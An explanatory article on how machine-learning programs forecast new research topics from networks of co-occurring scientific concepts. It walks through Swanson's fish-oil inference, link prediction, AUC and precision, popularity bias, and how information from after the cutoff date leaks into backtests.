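# Testing machine forecasts of research directions for leakage and missing literature

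## How machines forecast research topics and how the forecasts are scored

Forecasting research topics means using published papers to estimate which subjects scientists will take up next. Most forecasting programs reduce the literature to a list of concepts and a dated record of which ones have appeared together, then rank the combinations that have not yet appeared. A researcher can test a program on old papers by holding back the last few years of them, running the program on the rest, and comparing its ranking with the papers held back. The machine learning in these programs is fairly recent, but the underlying idea comes from library science and dates from 1986.

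### Swanson's inference

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical papers. One set reported that an ingredient of dietary fish oil can lower blood viscosity. The other reported abnormally high blood viscosity in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close up. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, a hypothesis he could not find in print.

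Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general form of this reasoning. One literature establishes that some factor A influences a bodily condition B, and a second establishes that B influences the course of a disease C. Anyone who read both could conclude that A might influence C. For the conclusion to be new, the two literatures must be "noninteractive", meaning that neither cites the other and no third paper cites them together. That isolation is the reason to suspect that nobody has noticed the connection. The chain points to an association "that may be worth investigating", but it does not prove that A affects C, since the effect of A on B may be too small to matter, for instance. Swanson and Smalheiser claimed novelty only relative to the printed record, because no one can know what a scientist has privately considered.

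A small clinical trial of the fish oil idea followed within two years. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil capsules and timed how long their fingers withstood cold. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took their first report as support for his method. The full results, in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), support the idea for only one form of the illness. In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another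 disease did not benefit.

Swanson and Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that lists the words shared by the titles of two sets of papers, excluding some 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then reads the titles containing each shared word and judges whether the word is a real B. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) calls this closed discovery, because the user supplies both A and C. In open discovery, the user supplies only a starting concept and the program has to propose the other concept.

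### Building a concept network

In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describe the number of possible A-B-C chains in the literature as astronomical, so the main task in open discovery is to filter them. One way to filter is to train a program on past literature to predict which kinds of concept pairs tend to become linked. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* recast Swanson's problem in this way for biomedicine, and Krenn and Zeilinger (2020) did so for quantum physics in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*. Their procedure is a good template for later work.

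To forecast research topics in quantum physics, Krenn and Zeilinger first built a list of concepts. They collected about 5,000 terms from the indices of 13 quantum physics books and from Wikipedia titles, added phrases that a keyword program had picked out of the titles and abstracts of 100,000 preprints, then merged synonyms and deleted mistakes. Each of the remaining concepts, about 6,300 in all, became a node in a network. They then went through 750,000 physics papers and linked two concepts whenever both occurred in the same title or abstract, giving the link the paper's date. The network had 1.7 million links out of roughly 20 million possible pairs. Link prediction ranks the unlinked pairs from most to least likely to connect.

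Later concept networks differ mainly in where they get their vocabulary. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) uses the existing concept hierarchy from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers that gives every concept a stable identifier. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, rejected existing lists, partly because they might lack the newest concepts. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Concepts*, used a language model to extract concepts from the papers of three computer science conferences, then clustered the results and gave each cluster one name. Extraction from text picks up new terms sooner but requires deciding afterwards which phrases mean the same thing. If "ViT" and "vision transformer" end up as two nodes, a link between one of them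 and a third concept may look new when it is not.

Wherever the vocabulary comes from, it also limits the forecast, because a ranking of pairs can only recombine concepts that already have names. Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne (2021), in *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs*, still described forecasting wholly new topics as an open challenge, and link prediction mostly avoids it.

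### A network small enough to score by hand

A hypothetical literature covers six concepts: fish oil, Raynaud's disease, blood viscosity, platelet clumping, vasoconstriction (the narrowing of blood vessels) and magnesium. It links fish oil and Raynaud's disease each to viscosity, clumping and vasoconstriction, and links magnesium only to vasoconstriction. That makes seven links among 15 possible pairs, so eight pairs remain unlinked.

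The simplest score for an unlinked pair is the number of neighbours the two concepts share. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, the report on a forecasting competition called Science4Cast, write it as

$$s_{ij} = |\Gamma(i) \cap \Gamma(j)|$$

where $\Gamma(i)$ is the set of concepts with a link to concept $i$. For fish oil and Raynaud's disease the two sets are identical, {viscosity, clumping, vasoconstriction}, so the score is 3. Magnesium's set is {vasoconstriction}, which overlaps with that of Raynaud's disease in one concept, so the score for that pair is 1. The program would therefore put fish oil and Raynaud's disease first.

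Every shared neighbour is a B in Swanson's sense, so the score is the number of A-B-C chains. It does not reflect how the terms in each chain are related. Swanson's argument depended on fish oil lowering blood viscosity, which is too high in Raynaud's patients. If fish oil had thickened the blood instead, the links and the score of 3 would have been the same.

Working systems combine many such quantities. Krenn and Zeilinger computed 17 for each pair of concepts and trained a neural network on them. These included how many links each concept has, what share of their neighbours overlaps, and how many paths of two, three and four steps connect them. Gu and Krenn used 141, many of them based on citation counts. The additional features improve the ranking, but most still describe position and popularity in the network.

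### The backtest and its cutoff date

A real forecast takes years to check, so researchers run a backtest, in which the program forecasts past events using only what was supposedly known before them. Krenn and Zeilinger first trained their neural network to use the literature as of 2002 to pick out the links that appeared by 2007. They then gave it the literature as of 2007, had it forecast the links that would appear over the next five years, and checked its forecasts against the literature as of 2012. The cutoff date of that test is the end of 2007, and nothing from later years may reach the program, whether as input or through training.

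Enforcing a cutoff date is harder than excluding later papers, because concept names and citation counts can also come from after the cutoff. *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutoff of June 25, 2025, and includes only papers published and concept names in use by that day. Yoon and colleagues count only the citations a paper had received by the year of the snapshot.

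The dates of the training outcomes also matter. Yoon and colleagues tested every method in two ways. In the easier test, the training and testing pairs both came from 2024–2025, so a program could learn from the period it had to forecast. In the harder test, the training outcomes came from 2022–2023, so a program had to forecast a later period than it had learned from, as someone forecasting today must. On papers from one of the conferences, a competing method scored 0.73 in the easier test and 0.53 in the harder one, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. The dates don't account for all of that drop, because half the concepts in the harder test were also missing from its training pairs.

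Two conventions affect what counts as a hit. First, some tests include pairs that have been linked before and may be linked again. *FOS* (2025), a benchmark of links between scientific subfields, separates these "recurrent" links from "emerging" ones, which join two subfields for the first time. Only emerging links fit the definition of link prediction used so far. Second, a predicted pair that is still unlinked when the test window closes counts as a miss, even if it is linked a month later.

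### AUC, precision and base rate

To show how the scoring works, the table ranks the eight unlinked pairs of the small network by number of shared neighbours, with ties in alphabetical order, and adds an invented outcome.

| Rank | Pair | Shared neighbours | Connects within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish oil – Raynaud's disease | 3 | yes |
| 2 | blood viscosity – platelet clumping | 2 | no |
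| 3 | blood viscosity – vasoconstriction | 2 | yes |
| 4 | platelet clumping – vasoconstriction | 2 | no |
| 5 | fish oil – magnesium | 1 | no |
| 6 | magnesium – Raynaud's disease | 1 | no |
| 7 | blood viscosity – magnesium | 0 | no |
| 8 | magnesium – platelet clumping | 0 | no |

The base rate is the share of all candidates for which the event happens, here two in eight, or 25%. Precision is the share of positive predictions that prove correct, and it depends on how many pairs from the top of the list count as predictions. If the top three count, two are correct and precision is 67%. If only the top two count, one is correct and precision is 50%. Picking pairs at random gives an expected precision equal to the base rate, so a precision figure means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

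AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that connected ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. It does not require a stopping point. Two pairs connected and six did not, which makes 12 comparisons. The connected pair in first place ranks above all six unconnected pairs. The connected pair in third place ranks above five of them and below the one in second place. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

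Adding 992 pairs that share no neighbours and never connect raises the AUC to 0.9995, because the third-placed pair still loses only one comparison, now out of 1,996. The top of the list does not change, so precision in the first three places is still 67%. A large pool of unlikely pairs can thus raise the AUC without making the forecast more useful to someone who reads only the top of the list.

Changing the base rate also distorts precision. Suppose a program flags 80% of the pairs that will connect and 10% of those that will not. If the test set has equal numbers of both, 89% of the program's flags are correct. If only one pair in a thousand connects, fewer than 1% are correct. Yoon and colleagues balanced their test set one to one. This is a legitimate way to compare methods, but the resulting success rates are a poor guide to how often a flag would be right among all the unlinked pairs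 in the field.

Two studies of computer vision papers show how few concept pairs become linked. Both forecast the first time a paper's text shows one concept using, combining with, replacing or contradicting another, which is a stricter criterion than both appearing in the same abstract. Sun and colleagues had 24.9 billion eligible pairs, of which 47,433 formed such a relation within the year, or about two in a million. Their AUC was 0.97. Their average precision, which averages the precision at each correct pair on the way down the list, was 0.006 out of a possible 1. That is about 3,000 times better than chance, but most of the pairs on the list were still wrong.

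Wang, Sun and Guo (2026), in *SCoR*, achieved an AUC of 0.95 on the same corpus and also examined the highest-ranked pairs directly. They first narrowed the field to 75 million candidate pairs, of which 0.0235% formed a relation. Of the 100 pairs their program then ranked highest, 12 formed a relation, compared with an expected 0.02 from random picking. This might satisfy someone willing to look through a hundred suggestions for a dozen good ones. However, the narrowing step had already discarded 63% of the relations that did form, so the program never ranked them.

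### Leakage and missing literature

Leakage and missing literature can both make these scores unreliable. Leakage occurs when the forecaster has access to information from after the cutoff date, or about the answer itself, and it can make the forecaster look more skilled than it is. In a backtest, the leaked information might be a citation count downloaded years after the cutoff.

Missing literature is earlier work absent from the data, so that a known idea looks new. A concept network built from titles and abstracts only shows links found in that text. Two concepts that are unlinked in the network may appear together in the body of a paper, or in what Smalheiser and colleagues describe as obscure journals and articles that lack internet indexing. Swanson's method has the same weakness because it infers that an idea is new when a search finds nothing. Critics have questioned how new some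 literature-based discoveries were.

Leakage and missing literature need separate corrections, because leakage makes a forecaster look more accurate than it is and missing literature makes its suggestions look more original than they are.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Even a clean backtest measures only how well a method predicts the chosen outcome. Link prediction forecasts what scientists will study, and Krenn and colleagues state that a predicted link carries no information about the importance of the connection. The linked concepts may not even be scientifically related, because the network records only that they appear together in papers. Wang and colleagues give the example of two techniques, one for recognising images and one for rebuilding three-dimensional scenes, that appear in the same paper without the paper relating them.

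Gu and Krenn built their system to forecast citations. It predicted whether an unlinked pair would collect more than a set number of citations within three years, and its AUC was above 0.9 in most experiments. But nearly all unlinked pairs stay unlinked and collect no citations, so a program can do well on this task largely by predicting which pairs will connect at all. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a second test using only pairs that did connect, in which the program had to distinguish pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Its AUC on the later period was a little above 0.67, which shows some skill at forecasting citations, but much less than the first result suggests.

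Neither measure shows whether a topic is worth studying. Gu and Krenn use citations as a stand-in for impact "for lack of better metrics". When they ranked every pair still unlinked in January 2023, "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first, which they call a very high-risk bet. Predictability may even count against an idea. Krenn and Zeilinger remark that forecasting trends cannot by itself lead to surprising ideas, since those would not have been predictable. Smalheiser and colleagues argue that the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, for example, a similar steroid may well help too, but a specialist will find that hypothesis dull. They suggest using scientists' judgements of which hypotheses are interesting to train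 programs, but no such data set existed when they wrote their essay.

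## Tests on past literature: what concept networks predict

Researchers have run backtests on concept networks in quantum physics, artificial intelligence, materials science and several other fields, with AUCs from 0.85 to above 0.99. These scores show that new links are far from random and that a program can learn to rank them. It is less clear how much these programs capture about science, because new links tend to form between concepts that are already popular and close together in the network, and a program that has learned only these patterns can score very well.

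### Quantum physics, 2020

Krenn and Zeilinger's network of about 6,300 quantum physics concepts produced the earliest of these scores. For the most recent test period, they gave their neural network the literature up to the end of 2012, and it ranked unlinked pairs of concepts by how likely they were to connect by the end of 2017. Its AUC was 0.85, and it also did clearly better than guessing on two earlier periods, ending in 1995 and 2005. They counted only pairs that shared less than 20% of their neighbours, because concepts that share more are often near-synonyms, whose eventual appearance in the same abstract is easy to predict.

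In one of Krenn and Zeilinger's examples, the new link joins "interaction-free measurement", a way of detecting an object without disturbing it, and the "Leggett-Garg inequality", a test of whether a system has definite properties even when nobody is observing it. By the end of 2012 each concept had about 140 links, but no title or abstract in the data contained both. A 2014 preprint combined them, was published in a leading physics journal and received roughly 100 citations within four years. Krenn and Zeilinger chose this pair at random to explain their features, so it does not count as a successful forecast.

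### The Science4Cast competition

Krenn and colleagues next built a network of AI research from 143,000 papers published from 1992 to 2020. It had 64,719 concepts, ten times as many as the earlier network, and 17.9 million links. In the Science4Cast competition, which ran from August to November 2021, entrants received the network as of 2017 and had to rank a list of unlinked pairs by how likely they were to connect by 2020. The organisers hid the names of the concepts, so entrants could use only the pattern of links and their dates.

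Krenn and colleagues then compared ten methods, several of them from the competition, on tasks that looked one, three or five years ahead. The best AUC for predicting that a pair of concepts would appear together in at least one paper was 0.93. For at least three papers, it was above 0.995. Krenn and colleagues call this pattern "quasi-deterministic". They checked for leakage, overfitting and duplicated data, and left the explanation to later work.

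Popularity probably explains much of it. Suppose that concepts appear in abstracts independently, and that over three years chance alone would give a pair of popular concepts an average of 0.1 joint papers and a pair of obscure ones 0.01. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the popular pair is about ten times as likely to get at least one joint paper and more than 900 times as likely to get at least three. Requiring three papers therefore removes most of the one-off links between obscure concepts, which are the hardest to predict.

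The mix of pairs in a test can matter as much as the method. Andrades and Ñanculef (2022), in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, describe their entry to the competition and compare it with the organisers' baseline, a neural network with 15 hand-built features. On the competition pairs, the baseline had an AUC of 0.879. On a practice set, where the task was to forecast 2017 from the network of 2014, a slightly modified version managed only 0.732. In 80% of the practice pairs, at least one concept had no links at all yet, compared with 36% of the competition pairs. A method that works by counting links has nothing to count for such a concept. (The concept list drew on papers up to 2020, so it included many terms that had not yet come into use in 2014.)

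### Counting links and learning from them

The most accurate Science4Cast methods combined machine learning with hand-designed features. Team oahciy, for example, calculated each concept's number of neighbours, its PageRank score (which gives more weight to links from well-connected concepts) and how much the neighbours of each pair of concepts overlapped, and tracked how these quantities changed over time. Methods that learned features from the data were less accurate. One of them converted each yearly network from 1994 to 2019 into numerical coordinates for every concept, then used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn how the coordinates changed.

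Krenn and colleagues also tried two formulas that involve no learning. One ranks each pair of concepts by the sum of their numbers of links. Network scientists usually multiply the two numbers, but the product is zero whenever one concept has no links. The other formula counts the neighbours the two concepts share, as in the six-concept network earlier. The sum outscored some of the learning methods, and the count of shared neighbours came "quite close" to the best of them.

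Simple counts did so well partly because the competition hid the concepts' names, so learning methods had only the links to work with. The counts already summarise much of the useful information in those links. One team found that a concept's number of links was the most important feature. A neural network can learn this on its own, but only 1–3% of the pairs connected, so it has few positive examples to learn from.

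The useful information also seems to come from concepts close to the pair. Andrades and Ñanculef used a graph neural network, which takes a piece of a network as its input. To save memory, they gave it only the concepts one step away from either member of the pair, discarded 65% of those at random and ignored dates. It still scored 0.877 on the competition pairs, almost exactly matching the baseline. On the practice set it did better than the baseline, especially where exactly one of the two concepts had no links yet (0.775 against 0.654).

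Gu and Krenn later gave the same 141 features to a standard neural network, a transformer and two methods based on decision trees. They ran 27 versions of their citation-forecasting task, and all four models reached AUCs above 0.9. With good features, the choice of model made little difference. Researchers still use designed features, but they no longer have to design them themselves. In MiroGraph, the system introduced in *Bridging Concepts*, one language model proposes features for each pair of concepts and others work out their values from the surrounding network.

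### Citations, materials science and OpenAlex

Gu and Krenn's network covers 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, with 26 million links from 21 million papers. They trained their main model on pairs that were unlinked in 2016, using the citations each pair had collected by 2019. They then tested it on 10 million random pairs that were unlinked in 2019, with the outcome known in 2022. The AUC was above 0.9 for most of the citation thresholds they tried, from 1 to 200. The average test pair collected 0.029 citations, and the highest-ranked pairs collected more than a thousand times as many. In a separate test of forecasts one to five years ahead, accuracy fell as the horizon grew.

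In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025), Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues also used the meaning of the concepts. They fine-tuned a language model to extract concepts from 221,000 abstracts and kept the concepts that had at least two words and appeared at least three times. The resulting network has 137,000 concepts and 13 million links. They trained their models on links formed between 2017 and 2019 and tested them on links formed between 2020 and 2022.

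The baseline, a neural network that used only link counts, had an AUC of 0.911. A second neural network used only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how abstracts use a concept, and scored 0.886. A graph neural network scored 0.929, and averaging its predictions with those of the embedding model raised the AUC to 0.943, the best result. Averaging two models that used the same kind of information hardly helped, so the text seems to have added information that the links lacked.

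In June 2026, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues reported even higher scores in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*. They used OpenAlex concepts from papers on quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. Their AUCs for forecasts one to five years ahead all fell between 0.954 and 0.967, which they present as an improvement on the roughly 0.90 of earlier models.

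The results are not directly comparable. Maillart and colleagues built a separate network for each year and linked two concepts only if enough papers that year contained both (two papers in the early 1990s, seven in 2023). Links could therefore disappear and return, and one of the inputs recorded whether a link already existed. That input was the most important one for forecasts five years ahead. The test evidently includes pairs that were already linked, which *FOS* would class as recurrent links. Predicting that an established combination will continue is much easier than predicting that a new one will appear.

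Maillart and colleagues also forecast how many papers would contain each pair. Their main quantum computing test split the data randomly 90/10 instead of by date, and more than 85% of the one-year forecasts came within 10% of the true number. In a second test, which held out the outcomes of 2022 and 2023, only 15% of the one-year forecasts for quantum computing came that close, and the share ranged from 8% to 16% across all four fields and horizons. The second test also used a smaller sample of papers and no field-by-field tuning, so the date split may not be the main cause of the drop. The first figure may also be higher because it includes pairs correctly forecast to have no papers. The AUC was about 0.95 or higher in both tests, despite the drop in the accuracy of the paper counts.

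| Study | Concepts | Forecast period | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krenn and Zeilinger | 6,300 in quantum physics | 2013–2017 | first joint paper | 0.85 |
| Krenn and colleagues | 64,719 in AI | one, three or five years | at least one joint paper | up to 0.93 |
| Krenn and colleagues | the same | the same | at least three joint papers | above 0.995 |
| Gu and Krenn | 37,960 in optics and quantum physics | 2019–2022 | citations above a threshold | mostly above 0.9 |
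| Marwitz and colleagues | 137,000 in materials science | 2020–2022 | first joint abstract | 0.91 (link counts), 0.94 (best) |
| Maillart and colleagues | OpenAlex concepts in four fields | one to five years | link present, new or old | 0.954–0.967 |

### What an AUC of 0.91 means for a list of predictions

Marwitz and colleagues report how many pairs each of their models flagged, which makes it possible to work out the precision behind an AUC. Their test set contained 2,000,000 randomly chosen unlinked pairs, of which 307 connected. The baseline flagged 121,362 pairs, and 213 of those connected:

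$$\text{precision} = \frac{213}{121{,}362} \approx 0.18\% \qquad \text{base rate} = \frac{307}{2{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.015\%$$

The baseline therefore found 69% of the new links, and its flags were 11 times as likely to be right as random picks, but only about 1 in 570 was correct. The model with the best AUC, 0.94, flagged 165,467 pairs, of which 253 were correct. It found more of the new links, but its precision was slightly lower, at 0.15%.

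These figures depend on the threshold for flagging a pair. Marwitz and colleagues flagged every pair that scored above 0.5 and did not look for a better threshold, since they mainly wanted to rank pairs. They also filled 30% of each training batch with pairs that connected, a far higher share than in reality. This helps a model learn from rare events, but it also makes it predict links much too often.

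Their results on Science4Cast show how much the threshold and the base rate matter. A baseline of the same design had almost the same AUC on that dataset, 0.909, which would have put it in second place. But about 0.5% of the Science4Cast pairs connected, 32 times the rate in the materials science test. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, which doesn't change the ranking or the AUC, increased precision from 8% to 49%, but the model then flagged only 5,765 pairs and missed 94% of the new links.

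A model can have a higher AUC than another and still produce a worse list. Wang and colleagues retrained one of Marwitz and colleagues' designs on computer vision papers and compared it with an early version of their own program. The early version had the higher AUC (0.94 against 0.90), but its average precision was almost nine times lower. Average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, which has little effect on AUC.

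### Popularity

The baseline in the materials science test is close to a pure test of popularity. It received 20 numbers for each pair of concepts, ten per concept. These gave the number of links the concept had in each of the five preceding years and the number of two-step paths that started from it in each of those years. None described how the two concepts were related, such as whether they shared a neighbour or belonged to the same subfield. The program could therefore learn little more than that well-connected and growing concepts acquire links. This approach reached an AUC of 0.91 in materials science and took second place in Science4Cast.

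The forecasts also reflect the popularity of concepts. Krenn and Zeilinger ranked the pairs of concepts that were still unlinked at the end of 2017. Six of their top ten combined "classical communication", the ordinary exchange of messages that many quantum protocols require, with terms such as "hybrid system" and "many body physics". The other four included either "quantum sensing" or "Weyl semimetal", a type of material. The top pair scored 1. The highest score was 0.52 among pairs whose concepts had few links, and 0.22 among those that also shared few neighbours.

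Network scientists have found the same problem outside the study of science. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the standard test of link prediction, in which a researcher hides some of a network's links and asks a program to tell them apart from random unlinked pairs. Because the hidden links are drawn at random from all links, a node with 100 links turns up among them 100 times as often, on average, as a node with one link. The random unlinked pairs don't have this bias, so a program can separate the two groups just by checking which nodes have many links.

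The size of this effect depends on how unequal the nodes are. Suppose that the logarithm of a node's number of links follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Among nodes drawn by way of their links, the mean of that logarithm rises to $\mu + \sigma^2$. Now score each pair by multiplying the two nodes' numbers of links. The logarithm of the score has mean $2\mu + 2\sigma^2$ for linked pairs and $2\mu$ for random pairs, with variance $2\sigma^2$ in both groups. The difference between a random linked pair and a random unlinked pair then has mean $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $2\sigma$, so the chance that the linked pair scores higher is

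$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ the AUC is 0.84, and with $\sigma = 1.5$ it is 0.93, in both cases without any information about which nodes belong together.

Aiyappa and colleagues found much the same in real networks when they tested 26 link-prediction methods on 90 of them. Scoring each pair of nodes by the product of their numbers of links gave an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. When the unlinked pairs were drawn with the same bias towards well-connected nodes as the linked pairs, this method fell to 0.54 and last place. Some more sophisticated methods rose sharply in the ranking, including a graph neural network that went from 14th to second. The corrected ranking also agreed better with how well the methods recommended 50 new neighbours for each node, a task closer to suggesting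 research topics.

*Link prediction in complex networks* (2026) reports that a score based only on numbers of links fell similarly on another set of networks, from 0.77 to 0.51. The better methods still outperformed that score, so they were detecting something besides popularity. The paper also cites work by Yılmaz and colleagues, who found that the bias persists when a test compares snapshots of a network from different dates, as backtests of concept networks do.

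Links in concept networks are spread very unequally. In the Science4Cast network, the average concept has 553 links, while "neural network" has 466,319 if repeated links count each time. The inequality has grown both in that network and in materials science. Krenn and Zeilinger, Gu and Krenn, and Marwitz and colleagues all compared concept pairs that became linked with ordinary pairs that stayed unlinked, without matching the two groups for popularity. A matched test would show how much of their accuracy remains when popularity is held equal.

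The forecasts can still be right, because popular concepts do gain more links, and that fact helps predict what scientists will write about next year. Matching for popularity instead tests whether a program's forecasts contain information about a particular combination beyond how popular its concepts are.

Gu and Krenn trained a separate neural network on each of their 141 features. The best feature was the Simpson similarity, the number of neighbours two concepts share divided by the number of neighbours of the less connected one. It had an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.948 for all 141 features together. Popularity affects this feature too, because a concept linked to nearly everything shares most of its partner's neighbours whatever the partner is. Some of the citation counts scored barely above 0.52 on their own. This fits with the much lower AUC, about 0.67 on the later data, that they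 got when they tested only pairs that did connect.

Popularity also helps explain why "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" ranked first among about 694 million unlinked pairs. Both subjects are heavily studied and cited. A program that relies heavily on such signals can rank the pair highly without any evidence that research on one would help the other.

### Distance

New links also tend to join concepts that are already close together. Of the 307 new links in the materials science test, 290 joined concepts that already shared a neighbour. The other 17 joined concepts three steps apart.

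However, being two steps apart means little in this network. "Mechanical property" and "X-ray diffraction" are linked to most other concepts, so two materials with nothing else in common are two steps apart if both are linked to X-ray diffraction. As a result, 43% of unlinked pairs were two steps apart, and only 0.03% of those later became linked. Ranking pairs by distance alone, with ties counted as half, gives an AUC of about 0.76. The baseline improves on this with an AUC of 0.91. Among pairs two steps apart, those it flagged were more than five times as likely to become linked as pairs picked at random.

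The baseline found 212 of the 290 new links between concepts two steps apart, but only one of the 17 between concepts three steps apart. The model that used only embeddings found six of the 17, and the best combined model found five. Text may help with distant combinations because two concepts can have related meanings before any paper connects their neighbourhoods, but 17 links are too few to measure the benefit well. Marwitz and colleagues consider distant links particularly interesting because they go beyond the more obvious directions, but the overall AUC mostly reflects closer links.

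### How useful a long list can be

Most of the predictions by Marwitz and colleagues fail, but they argue that having many false positives is "not a problem in itself", because a combination that nobody studied between 2020 and 2022 may still be a sensible idea. They add that scientists will judge the suggestions afterwards, so it is better to include some bad ideas than to lose a good one. Ten materials scientists found about a quarter of the suggestions tailored to them interesting.

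The argument has some merit, because a backtest counts an untried idea as a failure whether it is absurd or merely neglected. Low precision therefore does not prove that the suggestions are poor. But the baseline flagged 6% of the pairs in the test. At that rate, a network of 137,000 concepts would yield more than 500 million suggestions, too many for anyone to review. Marwitz and colleagues showed each scientist only a short selection, so the usefulness of such a system depends on how good its highest-ranked suggestions are.

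The highest-ranked predictions can be quite accurate. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, a 2026 study, reports that 72 of the 100 highest-ranked pairs of concepts connected within two years, against a base rate of 1.75%. The program's link forecaster also beat its forecaster of individual concepts' growth at all five cutoff dates, though only by 0.02 to 0.05 in average precision. This is further evidence that a pair's own history and surroundings add some predictive information beyond the popularity of its two concepts.

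In the harder computer vision task, a paper must relate the two concepts, not merely mention both. Wang and colleagues' final program got 12 of its top 100 predictions right, and the design from Marwitz and colleagues got seven. Twelve in 100 is about 500 times better than chance because so few pairs formed a relation. The 72 in 100 in power engineering is a higher score but only about 41 times better than chance.

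Favoring the safest predictions makes the top of a ranking more accurate, but those predictions are often the least informative. Krenn and colleagues suggest searching instead for anomalies, pairs of concepts with extreme values on some network measure. Krenn and Zeilinger had already tried a version of this, filtering their forecasts for concepts that had little in common. Their suggestions included pairing "topos theory", a branch of abstract mathematics, with "cyclic operation", and "critical exponent", a quantity from the physics of phase transitions, with "Reed-Muller code", a method of correcting errors in data. A backtest would probably score such a list poorly even if it contained a few excellent ideas, because few of the pairs would connect within five years.

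## How information from the future enters these tests

Later information can enter a backtest even when the program reads no papers published after the cutoff date. Someone who tests a 2017 forecast in 2021 has to take the list of concepts, the dates of the links and the citation counts from files as they stand in 2021. Any of those files may contain information from the years in between.

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) analyses the same problem in tests of trading strategies, where analysts call it look-ahead bias. Fonseca distinguishes the date a figure describes from the date it first became available. For example, a company might publish its 2017 profit in March 2018 and correct it in 2019. A backtest that uses the corrected figure for a decision in December 2017 relies on information that nobody had at the time.

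Fonseca defines a test as clean if the same program produces identical forecasts from two histories that match up to the cutoff date and differ afterwards. This suggests a simple way to check a concept network, by deleting every paper published after the cutoff date, rebuilding the network from the rest, and seeing whether the forecasts change.

### Concept lists compiled after the outcome

Science4Cast would fail that check. Krenn and colleagues drew its concept list from papers up to 2020, but entrants had to forecast from the network as of 2017. Andrades and Ñanculef report the same 64,719 concepts for the 2014 network. A phrase that first appeared in 2019 would therefore be an unlinked node in both networks.

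Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), in *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, describe the entry that came fourth, and their counts make it possible to estimate how many concepts were in this position. Among the million test pairs, there were 32,571 in which neither concept had any links and 297,545 in which exactly one had none. The organisers chose the pairs at random, so the share of concepts without links at the end of 2017 was about

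$$\frac{2 \times 32{,}571 + 297{,}545}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 18\%$$

or roughly 11,700 concepts. The same calculation for the practice set gives 52%, or 33,400 concepts, at the end of 2014.

Most of the 11,700 were about to enter the literature. In the 2019 network only 1,247 concepts still had no links, so about 89% of them had acquired at least one. This is what one would expect, because a phrase could only get on the list by appearing in a paper by 2020. But it means that an entrant who saw a node without links could be fairly sure that it would soon have some. (A few of these phrases may have appeared earlier, in abstracts that contained no other listed concept, so not all of them were new.)

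When Krenn and colleagues later compared ten methods, they added a rule about how many links the concepts in a test pair could have. Their preprint gives the rule as at most *c* links, where *c* is 0, 5 or 25. That is almost certainly a mistake, because *c* = 0 would then allow only pairs in which neither concept had any links. The competition used *c* = 0, and both concepts had links in two-thirds of its pairs. The rule makes sense as a minimum, in which case the versions with *c* = 5 and *c* = 25 leave out concepts that did not exist at the cutoff date, and the version with *c* = 0 includes them.

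### A concept the forecaster should not know about

A small hypothetical test shows how such a concept affects the score. The cutoff date is the end of 2017, and the list of five concepts includes BERT, a language model that Google introduced in October 2018. The other four already exist at the cutoff. "Language model" has 50 links to the rest of the literature, "image segmentation" 40, "sentiment analysis" 35 and "satellite image" 10, while BERT has none. The program ranks unlinked pairs by the sum of the two concepts' links, as Moutinho and colleagues did.

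| Pair | Sum of links | Connects by 2020 | Could a forecaster in 2017 name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| image segmentation – sentiment analysis | 75 | no | yes |
| language model – satellite image | 60 | yes | yes |
| BERT – language model | 50 | yes | no |
| sentiment analysis – satellite image | 45 | no | yes |
| BERT – image segmentation | 40 | no | no |
| BERT – sentiment analysis | 35 | yes | no |
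| BERT – satellite image | 10 | no | no |

A forecaster working in 2017 could have ranked only the three pairs without BERT. One of them connected, and it ranks above one of the two that did not, so the AUC is 0.50. With BERT there are seven pairs and three new links, and the AUC rises to 7/12, or 0.58, although the program has learned nothing more about the four existing concepts. If BERT had instead connected to "sentiment analysis" and "satellite image", the AUC would have fallen to 0.25. In both cases the base rate rises from one in three to three in seven.

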